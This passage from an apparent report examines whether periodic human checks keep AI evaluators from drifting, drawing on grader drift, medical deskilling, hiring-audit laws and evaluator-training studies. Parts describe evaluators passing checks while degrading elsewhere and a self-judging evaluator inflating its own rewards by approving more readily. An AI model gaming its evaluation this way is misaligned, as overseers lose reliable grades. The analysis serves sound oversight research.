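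The frozen human grades can also go out of date. If the refund policy changes, an outdated evaluator looks steady on the anchors, while one that follows the new policy seems to have drifted. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that people's standards can rise even without a policy change. Li therefore recommends regrading the anchors from time to time.

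Li's simulations were also simpler than real use. Each change happened all at once, so they don't show how well the method would catch a gradual one. The simulations also reused a single stored score for each item from each version of the evaluator, so an unchanged evaluator always gave an item the same score. A live evaluator's scores vary from run to run, so a baseline from a single round of scoring would be slightly wrong. Over many months, that small error could make the betting accounts grow enough to trigger a false alarm. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would reduce the risk.

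Each human check gives the company 300 recent answers with new human grades, which it can use as new anchors at no extra cost. The version of the evaluator that passed the check should score them, because otherwise any change made since the check would become part of the baseline. If the company keeps having the evaluator score the old anchors for a few more weeks, its record of the evaluator's behaviour will have no gap.

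## When the human standard itself moves

A human check compares the AI evaluator's grades with people's grades, but people's grades can also change. Support agents may start applying the same standard more leniently, perhaps because they are in a hurry. They may adopt a different standard, such as when the company shortens its refund window. Or they may lose the skill to apply the standard, for instance by forgetting policy details that an AI tool now looks up for them.

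A recency rule should make the evaluator follow a new standard only once someone responsible for the policy has approved it. Without safeguards, the rule will also make the evaluator follow graders who have become careless or forgotten what they knew. Suppose the agents check a sound evaluator, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, on 300 answers, 60 of them bad. They are in a hurry and pass 20 of the bad answers, 16 of which the evaluator fails. The evaluator passes only 232 of the 260 answers the agents pass, so its measured sensitivity drops to 0.89 and it fails the check. If a developer then loosens the grading prompt to match the agents, the evaluator will apply their leniency to 100,000 answers a week.

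To tell these changes apart, the company can have people regrade old answers:

| What has changed | Likely sign on old answers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Grades shift in one direction on most topics, and graders can't say why | Retrain the graders and repeat the check |
| The standard | Grades shift on one kind of answer, and graders can state the new rule | Approve or reject the rule, and update the evaluator only if it is approved |
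| Skill | Graders miss mistakes they used to catch, even with plenty of time | Train or replace the graders before trusting their grades |

### Researchers who rated the same idea twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested what happens when a team tunes an AI evaluator to one round of human ratings. In each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart, 63 researchers at Duke University rated six AI-written research ideas and one control, an idea taken from a published paper close to their field. The control was the same in both rounds, but nobody told the researchers it would return. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated eight qualities, such as originality and clarity.

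After the first round, the team adjusted the evaluator's scores on the eight qualities to match the human ones, and estimated how much each quality counted towards the overall score. On ideas held back from this fitting, the evaluator's error was 1.86, compared with 15.35 for a version that weighted all the qualities equally. These are probably squared errors, because an error on a 10-point scale can't reach 15 points. If so, the typical error was about 1.4 points, compared with 3.9 for the equally weighted version. The tuned evaluator then picked six ideas for each person's second round, from the same pool of 100 as the first six.

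The second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher on average, but the control's score rose by 0.44 points even though the control had not changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtracted each person's change on the control from the same person's change on the AI ideas. For example, if someone's average rose from 5.0 to 5.5 for the AI ideas and from 7.0 to 8.0 for the control, the adjusted change was 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. Over all 63 people, the adjusted change averaged −0.156, in line with 0.29 − 0.44. The 95% interval ran from −0.766 to 0.454, so the adjusted scores showed no detectable gain from the tuning.

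That interval also includes 0.29, so the whole gain could have been real. The rise in the control was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01). Each person rated only one control, and the ratings were so noisy that one person's score had to move by about 4.4 points to count as a real change. A separate group of 24 people rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, and their scores rose by only 0.13. Subtracting 0.13 instead of 0.44 would leave a gain of 0.16.

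The two rounds also shared almost half of their AI ideas, which would dilute any gain. Among ideas that appeared in only one round, the raw improvement was 0.57 points and the adjusted improvement was 0.12, again too small to distinguish from zero.

The study gives firmer evidence that experts are inconsistent. The intraclass correlation between a person's two overall scores for the control was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores. The weight people gave to each quality did not change detectably, so their priorities seem to have stayed the same while their scores varied. Tuning an evaluator to each new round would partly mean fitting it to that inconsistency.

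The company could make the same mistake with its pass rate. If agents pass 80% of answers in one human check and 84% in the next, they should also regrade some answers from the first check. If the pass rate on those answers also rises by four points, the chatbot has probably not improved.

### Criteria that form during grading

Graders often work out what they want while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied developers who graded a language model's outputs with help from AI. The developers kept revising their criteria, partly because reading the outputs helped them refine what they were looking for. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and compare it to teachers updating a rubric as they discover common errors. They suggest reassessing earlier outputs after changing the criteria.

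Criteria drift during a human check can leave one sample graded by two standards. Suppose an agent decides at answer 180 that a good refund answer must mention the deadline. Unless the agent regrades the earlier answers, which could take up to three hours, the evaluator will be compared with one standard on the first 180 answers and another on the last 120. Settling the rubric on a separate pilot batch and saving later ideas for the next check takes less work.

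The rubric may keep changing, because people's criteria depend partly on the outputs they have seen. Shankar and colleagues warn that any change to the system, such as a new model, can set off criteria drift again. The company's agents may need a new pilot batch after each major chatbot release.

### When bad answers become rare

Graders' strictness can also depend on how many bad items they see. People looking for something usually become more reluctant to report it when it is rare. This matters in cancer screening, where well under 1% of cases contain a target, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). But Levari and colleagues (2018) found that as targets became rare, people counted more borderline cases as targets.

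According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both effects are reliable, and the direction can depend on whether people are told after each case if they were right. Experience may also matter, since in *Hip fracture or not?* experts were less ready to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices were more ready.

Either effect could distort a human check. Suppose the chatbot improves until only 15 of 300 answers are bad, and the evaluator catches 12 of them. With so few bad answers, the agents start to fail 15 clumsy but correct answers as well. The evaluator passes nearly all of those, so its measured specificity drops from 0.80 to about 0.43. The agents' own fail rate is 10% instead of 5%, so the chatbot's improvement from an earlier fail rate of 20% looks a third smaller than it is.

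The company can keep the mix constant by adding old answers that people have already failed. Adding 56 of them to these 300 would bring the share of bad answers back to 20%. The extra answers should not count towards the pass rate, but the company can use them to check whether the agents still fail answers they used to fail.

### Examination markers

Examination boards have long dealt with markers whose standards change. In *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, Quellmalz (1980) distinguished rater drift, where a marker gradually departs from the shared criteria within one session, from scale instability, where markers apply the criteria differently in different sessions. The company could have rater drift during a five-hour grading session and scale instability between one check and the next.

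Drift in human marking can have small effects in large, supervised programmes. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that marking was fairly stable for mathematics and became slightly stricter for short English answers. For essays, markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Overall, drift changed students' results by less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. *Marking consistency metrics an update* found that marking consistency in England neither improved nor deteriorated between 2013 and 2017.

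These results are reassuring about what supervision can achieve, but they don't show how far unsupervised graders would drift. An examination result also combines many marks, so one marker's leniency can offset another's strictness. Such differences are less likely to cancel out in a human check with three graders.

### Doctors who work without their AI tool

A faulty evaluator can look sound when the human agents checking it have lost skill. Suppose the evaluator misses 24 of 60 bad answers, and agents who have forgotten parts of the refund policy miss 12 of the same 24. The agents mark 48 answers as bad, and the evaluator catches 36 of those. Its measured specificity is 0.75, just enough to pass, although its true specificity is 0.60. Hiding the evaluator's verdicts during the check would not help, because the agents no longer know the policy well enough to recognize the 12 answers as bad.

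The main evidence that working with AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the tool available. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

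| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and were less focused without it.

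The last row of the table gives a reason for doubt. In an earlier trial, the same tool had raised detection by about 20%. A similar increase here would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%. Instead, detection with the tool on was below 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive even with the tool on.

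The patients may well have differed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

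Other studies have not found the same decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years, half of them with AI. In procedures without it, doctors with high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates showed no significant change. The study was not randomised, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the team included developers of the AI system.

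Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, the difference between the periods before and after AI was not statistically significant in either group, though the study could have missed a modest decline.

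The studies may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using the tool. Graders under a recency rule are more like the Polish doctors, because they may use AI every working day and put it aside only for the check. But spotting a polyp on a moving image is very different from judging a refund answer, so we can't use the size of the Polish decline to predict how much graders' skill would decline.

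If everyone uses AI all the time, it also becomes harder to find out whether people are losing their unaided skill. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that American veterans' hospitals decided to buy detection tools for all their sites after adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites that tried them. The study's first author, Jason Dominitz, still considers the loss of unaided skill an open question. Once every site has the tool, hospitals will have to switch it off to test how well doctors perform without it.

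### Keeping graders steady

The simplest safeguard is to mix answers from an earlier check into the new one, without identifying them as repeats, and compare people's old and new grades. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes this as common practice in testing, where it is called trend scoring. If the company takes the repeated answers from its fixed anchor set, it can see whether the people's grading, the AI evaluator's grading or both have changed on the same answers.

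The company has to choose the controls carefully, because using 25 answers that an agent passed and 25 that the agent failed can make the agent seem to have become more lenient. Suppose 20% of answers are bad and the agent misjudges 10% of all answers at random. Nearly a third of the agent's fails are then mistakes, compared with 3% of the passes. If the agent regraded all 50 answers, about nine of the fails would become passes and only three of the passes would become fails, even if the agent's standard had not moved.

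In a random sample of 50, grades that change by chance should go from fail to pass about as often as from pass to fail. If nine grades change and eight go from fail to pass, the agent has probably become more lenient, because chance would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time.

Controls show whether graders have changed, but not whether they were right in the first place. Examination boards check that with seeds, which are items with an agreed mark. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), by England's examinations regulator Ofqual, explains that senior examiners choose the seeds and set their marks before live marking begins. Examiners then mark them without knowing which items are seeds. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the work.

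If 5% of the answers in a 300-answer check were seeds, there would be only 15. If the company paused any agent who got four or more of them wrong, it would catch 70% of agents who misjudge three answers in ten, and wrongly pause about 6% of those who misjudge one in ten. Detecting smaller lapses would require more seeds, or results pooled over several checks.

Examiners also have to earn and keep permission to mark. *Online standardisation* describes a qualification phase that they must pass before they start live marking. According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, boards may pause examiners who give a seed a very different mark, then retrain and check them before they continue. Some systems use "daily qualification" items, which *Quality of marking* counts as monitoring. The company could likewise require each agent to pass a short set of seeds before every human check, so that the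 graders have also been checked recently.

To preserve skill, agents also need regular practice without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to the Polish study, recommends scheduled periods with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. A human check every 60 days gives each agent only about five hours of practice. The company could add 20 unaided answers a week, with feedback from a senior colleague, and keep their scores separate from those for AI-assisted work.

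### When the new standard is better

All these safeguards favour the old standard, which may have been worse. Developers who revise their criteria after reading more outputs may have noticed a real fault that the first rubric missed. The expert at Honeycomb who realised he had been inconsistent presumably graded better afterwards. Even a loss of unaided skill can have a benefit. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who leave part of the detection to AI may spend more attention on other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

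A company that never changed its standard would preserve its early mistakes. But the size or direction of a shift doesn't show whether it is an improvement, since graders who become stricter may have learned something or may just be irritable. The company can ask them to write the change down as a rule, then have other agents apply that rule to old answers without seeing the earlier grades. If the agents agree with one another, the rule is at least clear enough to use. Someone outside the evaluator's team can then decide whether the rule serves customers better, perhaps by checking whether customers had to write in again after getting answers that fail it.

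This procedure will reject some good changes, because experts can't always explain what they have learned. An adjudicator can keep such cases for discussion instead of forcing them into the rubric or discarding them.

Once the company adopts a new standard, it has to regrade its seeds and anchors, update the evaluator and run a new human check. It should also grade one sample under both standards. If 80% of the answers pass under the old standard and 74% under the new one, managers will know that a six-point drop on the day of the switch comes from the new standard, not the chatbot.

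## Existing rules that demand a recent check, and whether they are followed

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

### What New York's audit measures

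Under the rules that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects. The groups are the sexes, the racial and ethnic categories, and the combinations of the two. The auditor then compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, but American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

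A tool that picked candidates at random would have ratios close to 1, which the audit would show as an excellent result. The audit doesn't require anyone to judge whether the tool picks the people a good recruiter would pick, so it is not a human check.

The rule also has a time limit but no triggers, so a vendor update doesn't require a new audit. Even if every audit caught every harmful change, a harmful change would last six months on average before the next audit.

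Much depends on the auditor, because the city's rules don't specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that data reliability was one of the problems they met when their firm, Eticas.ai, built software to automate the audits.

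*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) identifies a further weakness. The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and its worked example seems to merge everything before calculating the ratios. Merging can hide a bias that is present in every job, as in these invented figures:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales jobs | 240 of 400 (60%) | 315 of 700 (45%) | 0.75 |
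| Management jobs | 120 of 600 (20%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse in both jobs, but more of them apply for the job that is easier to get, so the merged ratio is perfect.

### Few published audits

Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find public audit results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

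The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer who says that recruiters give the score the same weight as other factors needs no audit, and an outsider can't tell whether the claim is true.

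Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", since a missing report could mean either that the employer is exempt or that it is breaking the law. They also found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results could also have decided they were exempt.

The city's own enforcement did little to settle the matter. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found 17 potential problems, so the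 department had caught at most one in 17 of them. (These were only potential violations, because the Comptroller's staff also had to work out which employers the law covered.)

Complaints could not replace inspections. The department received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent 75% of them to the wrong place. Even with a perfect helpline, few rejected candidates would know that a tool had scored them, let alone that its audit was out of date.

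DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The city has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither step is yet evidence that more employers are getting audits.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's new law has no expiry date, but it gives employers a reason to have people judge candidates. The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, education, housing, lending and health care. The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026, but they were not yet final in early December.

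Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Rule 6.2 presumes that an AI score, ranking or recommendation influenced the decision if it was "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". The deployer here is the employer, who can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding:

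- reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the expertise to reach an independent conclusion

A decision that went against the AI's output also counts as evidence. In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the first name on the AI's list.

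An employer that rebuts the presumption is exempt from several duties. Otherwise, it must send a rejected candidate an explanation within 30 days and answer a request for more information within 15 days. If the candidate asks for a person to reconsider the decision, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, in which AI "may not assist".

The Attorney General's office had considered a stricter standard of independence. In the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, it asked for comments on two versions of the rule. Under the first, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker "recorded an independent judgment before the ADMT output was made available" (ADMT is the act's abbreviation for the technology). Under the second, it was enough for the decision-maker to have reviewed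 other substantial information with the necessary authority and understanding. The adopted passages that Staney quotes are closer to the second.

A judgment recorded before the person sees the AI's score is much better evidence. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, crowd workers could read every excerpt in full but still deferred to GPT-4's suggestions. A manager who sees a score of 92 before an interview may be just as easily swayed, however long the interview lasts.

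The adopted wording still allows the better method. If a manager decides before seeing the score, nobody has reviewed the score "before or during" the process, so this presumption shouldn't apply. An employer could pick 300 applications at random, have managers decide on them with the scores hidden, and then compare those decisions with the tool's recommendations. The 300 decisions would be independent under the rules and would also serve as a human check of the tool. However, the quoted rules don't require this comparison, so an employer can satisfy them for years with a tool that nobody has tested.

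Counting disagreement as evidence rewards a manager who overrules a bad score, but it also rewards one who occasionally overrules a good score to appear independent. An employer can guard against this by having managers write down their reasons and asking a colleague to read some of them.

California's rules, which take effect on the same day, set a higher threshold. They apply only if technology "substantially replaces" human decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They don't cover a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules use much the same criteria, but there an employer is covered by default once someone has looked at the score.

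### Essays that people score again

Examination bodies can build the human check into the scoring. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that a computer program would score every written answer in Texas's standardised school tests first, and that people would then re-score a quarter of them. The Texas Education Agency had built the program using about 3,000 answers that people had already scored in two rounds.

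An answer goes to a person if the program has low confidence in its score or doesn't recognise the type of answer, for example because it contains a lot of slang or is partly in another language. This corrects scores that are likely to be wrong. People also re-score a random sample, which shows how often the program is wrong on answers that would not otherwise go to a person.

Suppose a state has a million answers and people re-score 250,000, of which the program flagged 200,000 and the state drew 50,000 at random from the rest. People change 30% of the flagged scores and 5% of the random ones. Over all the re-scored answers, the program was wrong 25% of the time. But the 750,000 answers that nobody re-scored resemble the random group, so about 37,500 of them probably have a wrong score. (These figures are invented.)

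The random sample would matter more if a state replaced such a program with a general-purpose language model. As the 2026 studies by Dev and colleagues and by Sunkavalli showed, such models can outdo non-expert graders on school essays, but a new version may be stricter or more lenient than the last. A version that marks everyone too generously may report confidence just as high as the one before, in which case the low-confidence route would send hardly any extra essays to people. The random sample would reveal the shift, as long as the people scoring it can't see the machine's scores.

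Every round of tests gets its own human scores, so the results can't go out of date the way a yearly audit can. To work as a recency rule, though, the procedure also needs a limit on how many scores in the random sample people can change before the agency has to send the remaining essays to human scorers or hold back the results.

### Approving a marking system again

Universities set their own rules on the use of AI in marking. The University of Melbourne lets staff use it to help evaluate work if they review its output, while the University of Sydney prohibits AI-driven marks in assessments that count towards a final grade. Biranchi Poudyal argues in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, November 2026) that a university's approval of such a system should lapse when an update materially changes what the system does.

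Poudyal imagines a university that approves a tool to help a lecturer write feedback. An update then lets the tool propose grades and upload them. The lecturer still clicks "Confirm", but the software has already suggested the grade and given its reasons. Feedback helps a student learn, whereas a grade can decide whether the student continues the course, so approving the tool for feedback provides no basis for using it to grade. Poudyal would also require a review when a system's role in misconduct cases changes, or when an update means that humans intervene later in the assessment.

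The European Union's AI Act provides some precedent. From December 2027, its rules for high-risk systems will cover those that evaluate learning outcomes. The Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification but, like the FDA's change plans for medical devices, exempts certain changes that the provider documented in advance.

Software changes so often that an academic board required to approve every update would either become a bottleneck or stop reading the applications. Poudyal would therefore limit reviews to material changes, but that makes the proposal weaker against evaluator drift. A provider can swap the underlying model without changing the tool's purpose or the lecturer's role, yet every grade may change. Poudyal does want a university to test a modified AI-text detector on relevant student writing before its scores can affect a misconduct case.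 The same test would be sensible for a grading tool whenever its model changes, and it wouldn't need a board meeting.

### Who checks, who can opt out and what a breach costs

| Rule | Who checks compliance | How a user can stay outside the rule | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's yearly bias audit | A city agency | Decide that the tool doesn't "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, with a new violation each day |
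| Colorado's presumption | The Attorney General | Show that a person judged the candidate independently | Up to $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to put it right |
| Re-scoring in Texas | The agency that runs the tests | Schools can't, but the agency can change the share that people re-score | Wrong scores for students, and a loss of public trust |
| Renewed university approval (a proposal) | The university's own academic officials | Class an update as minor | Whatever the university decides |

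New York's fines add up daily, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500. But if the employer put its chance of getting caught at 1%, the expected fine would be about $5,500, which may be less than the price of an audit.

Colorado's penalties are higher, but enforcement will start slowly. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under the act, and according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill summary, the employer first gets 60 days to correct the violation if it can be corrected. A federal court also put enforcement on hold in April 2026, at the joint request of the Attorney General and the AI company xAI, which is challenging the state's AI law. According to the National Law Review, many of xAI's claims became moot when the legislature replaced the earlier version of the law, but the hold still lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

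The Attorney General has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply. The complaint about timing may be fair, since the final rules will arrive only weeks before the law takes effect. But an employer who merely neglects to keep records of human review would face little risk of enforcement in the meantime.

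The two laws also place the burden of proof differently. In New York, an employer can conclude that it is exempt without telling the city, which then has to discover any error itself. An employer in Colorado whose manager saw the score needs evidence that the score didn't matter. Financial auditors have even less freedom, because their standards specify when a test is too old and regulators inspect their files. British hospitals, however, can set their own timetable under the Royal College's guidance.

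A city could keep the yearly audit and adopt Colorado's burden of proof. Employers would have to declare every hiring tool they use, the date of its last audit, and their reasons for considering any tool exempt. An inspector could then look for out-of-date audits and weak reasons for exemption instead of guessing what a missing report means. The customer-service company can do the same with its own AI evaluators and set its software to reject verdicts from any evaluator whose audit is out of date.

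## Whether recent human checks can keep scalable oversight from drifting

A company can obey a recency rule to the letter and still rely on a bad AI evaluator. The argument for the rule depends on four premises:

1. People can judge the items in the human check.
2. The AI evaluator treats checked and unchecked items alike.
3. The checked items resemble the ones on which mistakes matter most.
4. After a failed check, someone repairs the evaluator instead of merely raising its score on the next check.

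If all four hold, each check either confirms that the evaluator still grades as people would or leads to a repair. If any fails, the evaluator can keep passing checks while its grades get worse. The danger is greater in scalable oversight than in customer service, because AI developers use evaluators' grades to train other models. These models can include the next evaluators, which may then inherit the mistakes.

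### How well experts judge a single item

Maintainers decide which code changes an open-source project accepts, so few people are better placed to judge a change. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers to review 296 changes written by AI. These were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check whether a change works, and 265 had passed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written ones.

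That figure is low partly because the maintainers had to work without some of their usual checking tools. On average they rated the human changes 90% of the way to acceptable, so many rejections were probably over minor problems. Even so, an AI evaluator that approved all 47 would have disagreed with the maintainers about a third of the time.

METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that 34% would count as 50%. After the correction, the models still scored an average of 24.2 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than with the maintainers, compared with 34.9 points before it. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, without the feedback a human programmer would normally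 get.

These tests grade the same code the same way every time, so a fixed anchor set would have shown no drift. Only new human grades showed that the tests measured just part of what maintainers want.

A widening gap would be a stronger argument for repeating such reviews. METR found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. But when METR counted only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to show a trend.

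### Whether the checked items stand for the rest

The company can keep its evaluator from grading checked answers differently from the rest by drawing the sample for human checking only after the evaluator has graded the week's answers. This safeguard fails if a developer reruns the evaluator for the check with a newer model or more time to reason, because people are then checking a different evaluator.

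Making the sample represent the answers that matter most is harder, because serious mistakes are often rare. If the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a week and one in 1,000 reveals another customer's address, 100 answers a week do so, but a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them.

A narrow sample does more harm when developers also use it to repair the evaluator. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examines models that train repeatedly on their own output after a filter has removed the bad examples. If the filter's criteria come from a small local dataset, the filter keeps examples that resemble that dataset, and the model's output becomes less varied. A company that checked and repaired its evaluator only on refund questions could likewise end up with one that grades most other questions poorly.

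### A better score from a worse evaluator

An evaluator can improve on the check and get worse elsewhere even if nobody has reused the check items. In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained AI evaluators on their own grades. The evaluator decided whether an answer met each rule in a rubric and explained why. A copy of the evaluator then scored the explanation from 0 to 4, and training rewarded high scores. The researchers updated the copy after every step so that it always matched the evaluator. People had verified the right verdicts on some hard rules for 100 prompts, but the researchers used those verdicts only to decide when to stop training.

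The table shows the results for the smaller of two Qwen models:

| | Before training | Around step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hard rules that people had verified | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on the full set of rules | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy on medical conversations | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

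A developer who looked only at the first row would have kept training to the end and chosen an evaluator that was worse than the original on the full set of rules. Liu and colleagues avoided this by also tracking how closely the copy's scores matched scores that people had verified. The match was best near step 130 and then declined. In the two other models they trained, accuracy on the hard rules had also slipped by the end, so the simple check would have been enough.

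In another version of the experiment, the copy answered yes or no to each question, just as the evaluator did. The rewards rose by half, but accuracy stayed at 73%. Training had made the model more likely to answer yes, so its copy was also more likely to approve.

A company that repairs its evaluator after a failure should therefore test it on ordinary answers and unrelated topics, as well as on new examples of the mistakes that caused the failure.

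### A simple model of inherited error

Suppose each new evaluator learns from its predecessor's grades. It inherits the predecessor's error and adds some of its own, e. Human grades remove a share w of the inherited error:

new error = (1 − w) × previous error + e

The error stops growing when people remove as much as each generation adds, which happens when w × error = e. The ceiling is therefore e/w. Without human grades, w is zero and the error after n generations is n × e, which has no ceiling. With e = 0.02 and w = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.20:

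| Generations | Error with human grades | Error without them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Error differs little with and without human grades for the first few generations, so someone running a short trial could wrongly conclude that the grades are a waste of money. The ceiling on error may also be too high to accept. Halving it requires human grades that remove twice as much of the inherited error, or evaluators that add half as much new error.

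The model assumes that errors always add up. If each generation's error went in a random direction, some would cancel out, and the typical total after 20 generations without human grades would be about 0.09 instead of 0.40. The total also can't exceed 1 if it measures the share of grades that are wrong.

People make mistakes too, and if the human standard is off by b in the same direction, the error levels off at b + e/w. When b is 0.05, this is 0.25, and more grading of the same kind can't bring the error below 0.05.

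Using a single w also ignores differences between kinds of error. w is zero for a mistake that never appears among the human-graded items. If a tenth of each generation's new error is of this kind, that tenth will have added 0.10 to the total error after 50 generations, while the rest levels off.

Finally, a recency rule calls for a repair only after a failed check, rather than a small correction in every generation. Suppose a check fails any evaluator with an error above 0.10, and the repair halves the error. An error that reaches 0.12 then drops to 0.06 before climbing again, so it never gets near 0.20. This works only if the checks catch the failures and the repairs actually reduce the error.

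### Training on model-generated data

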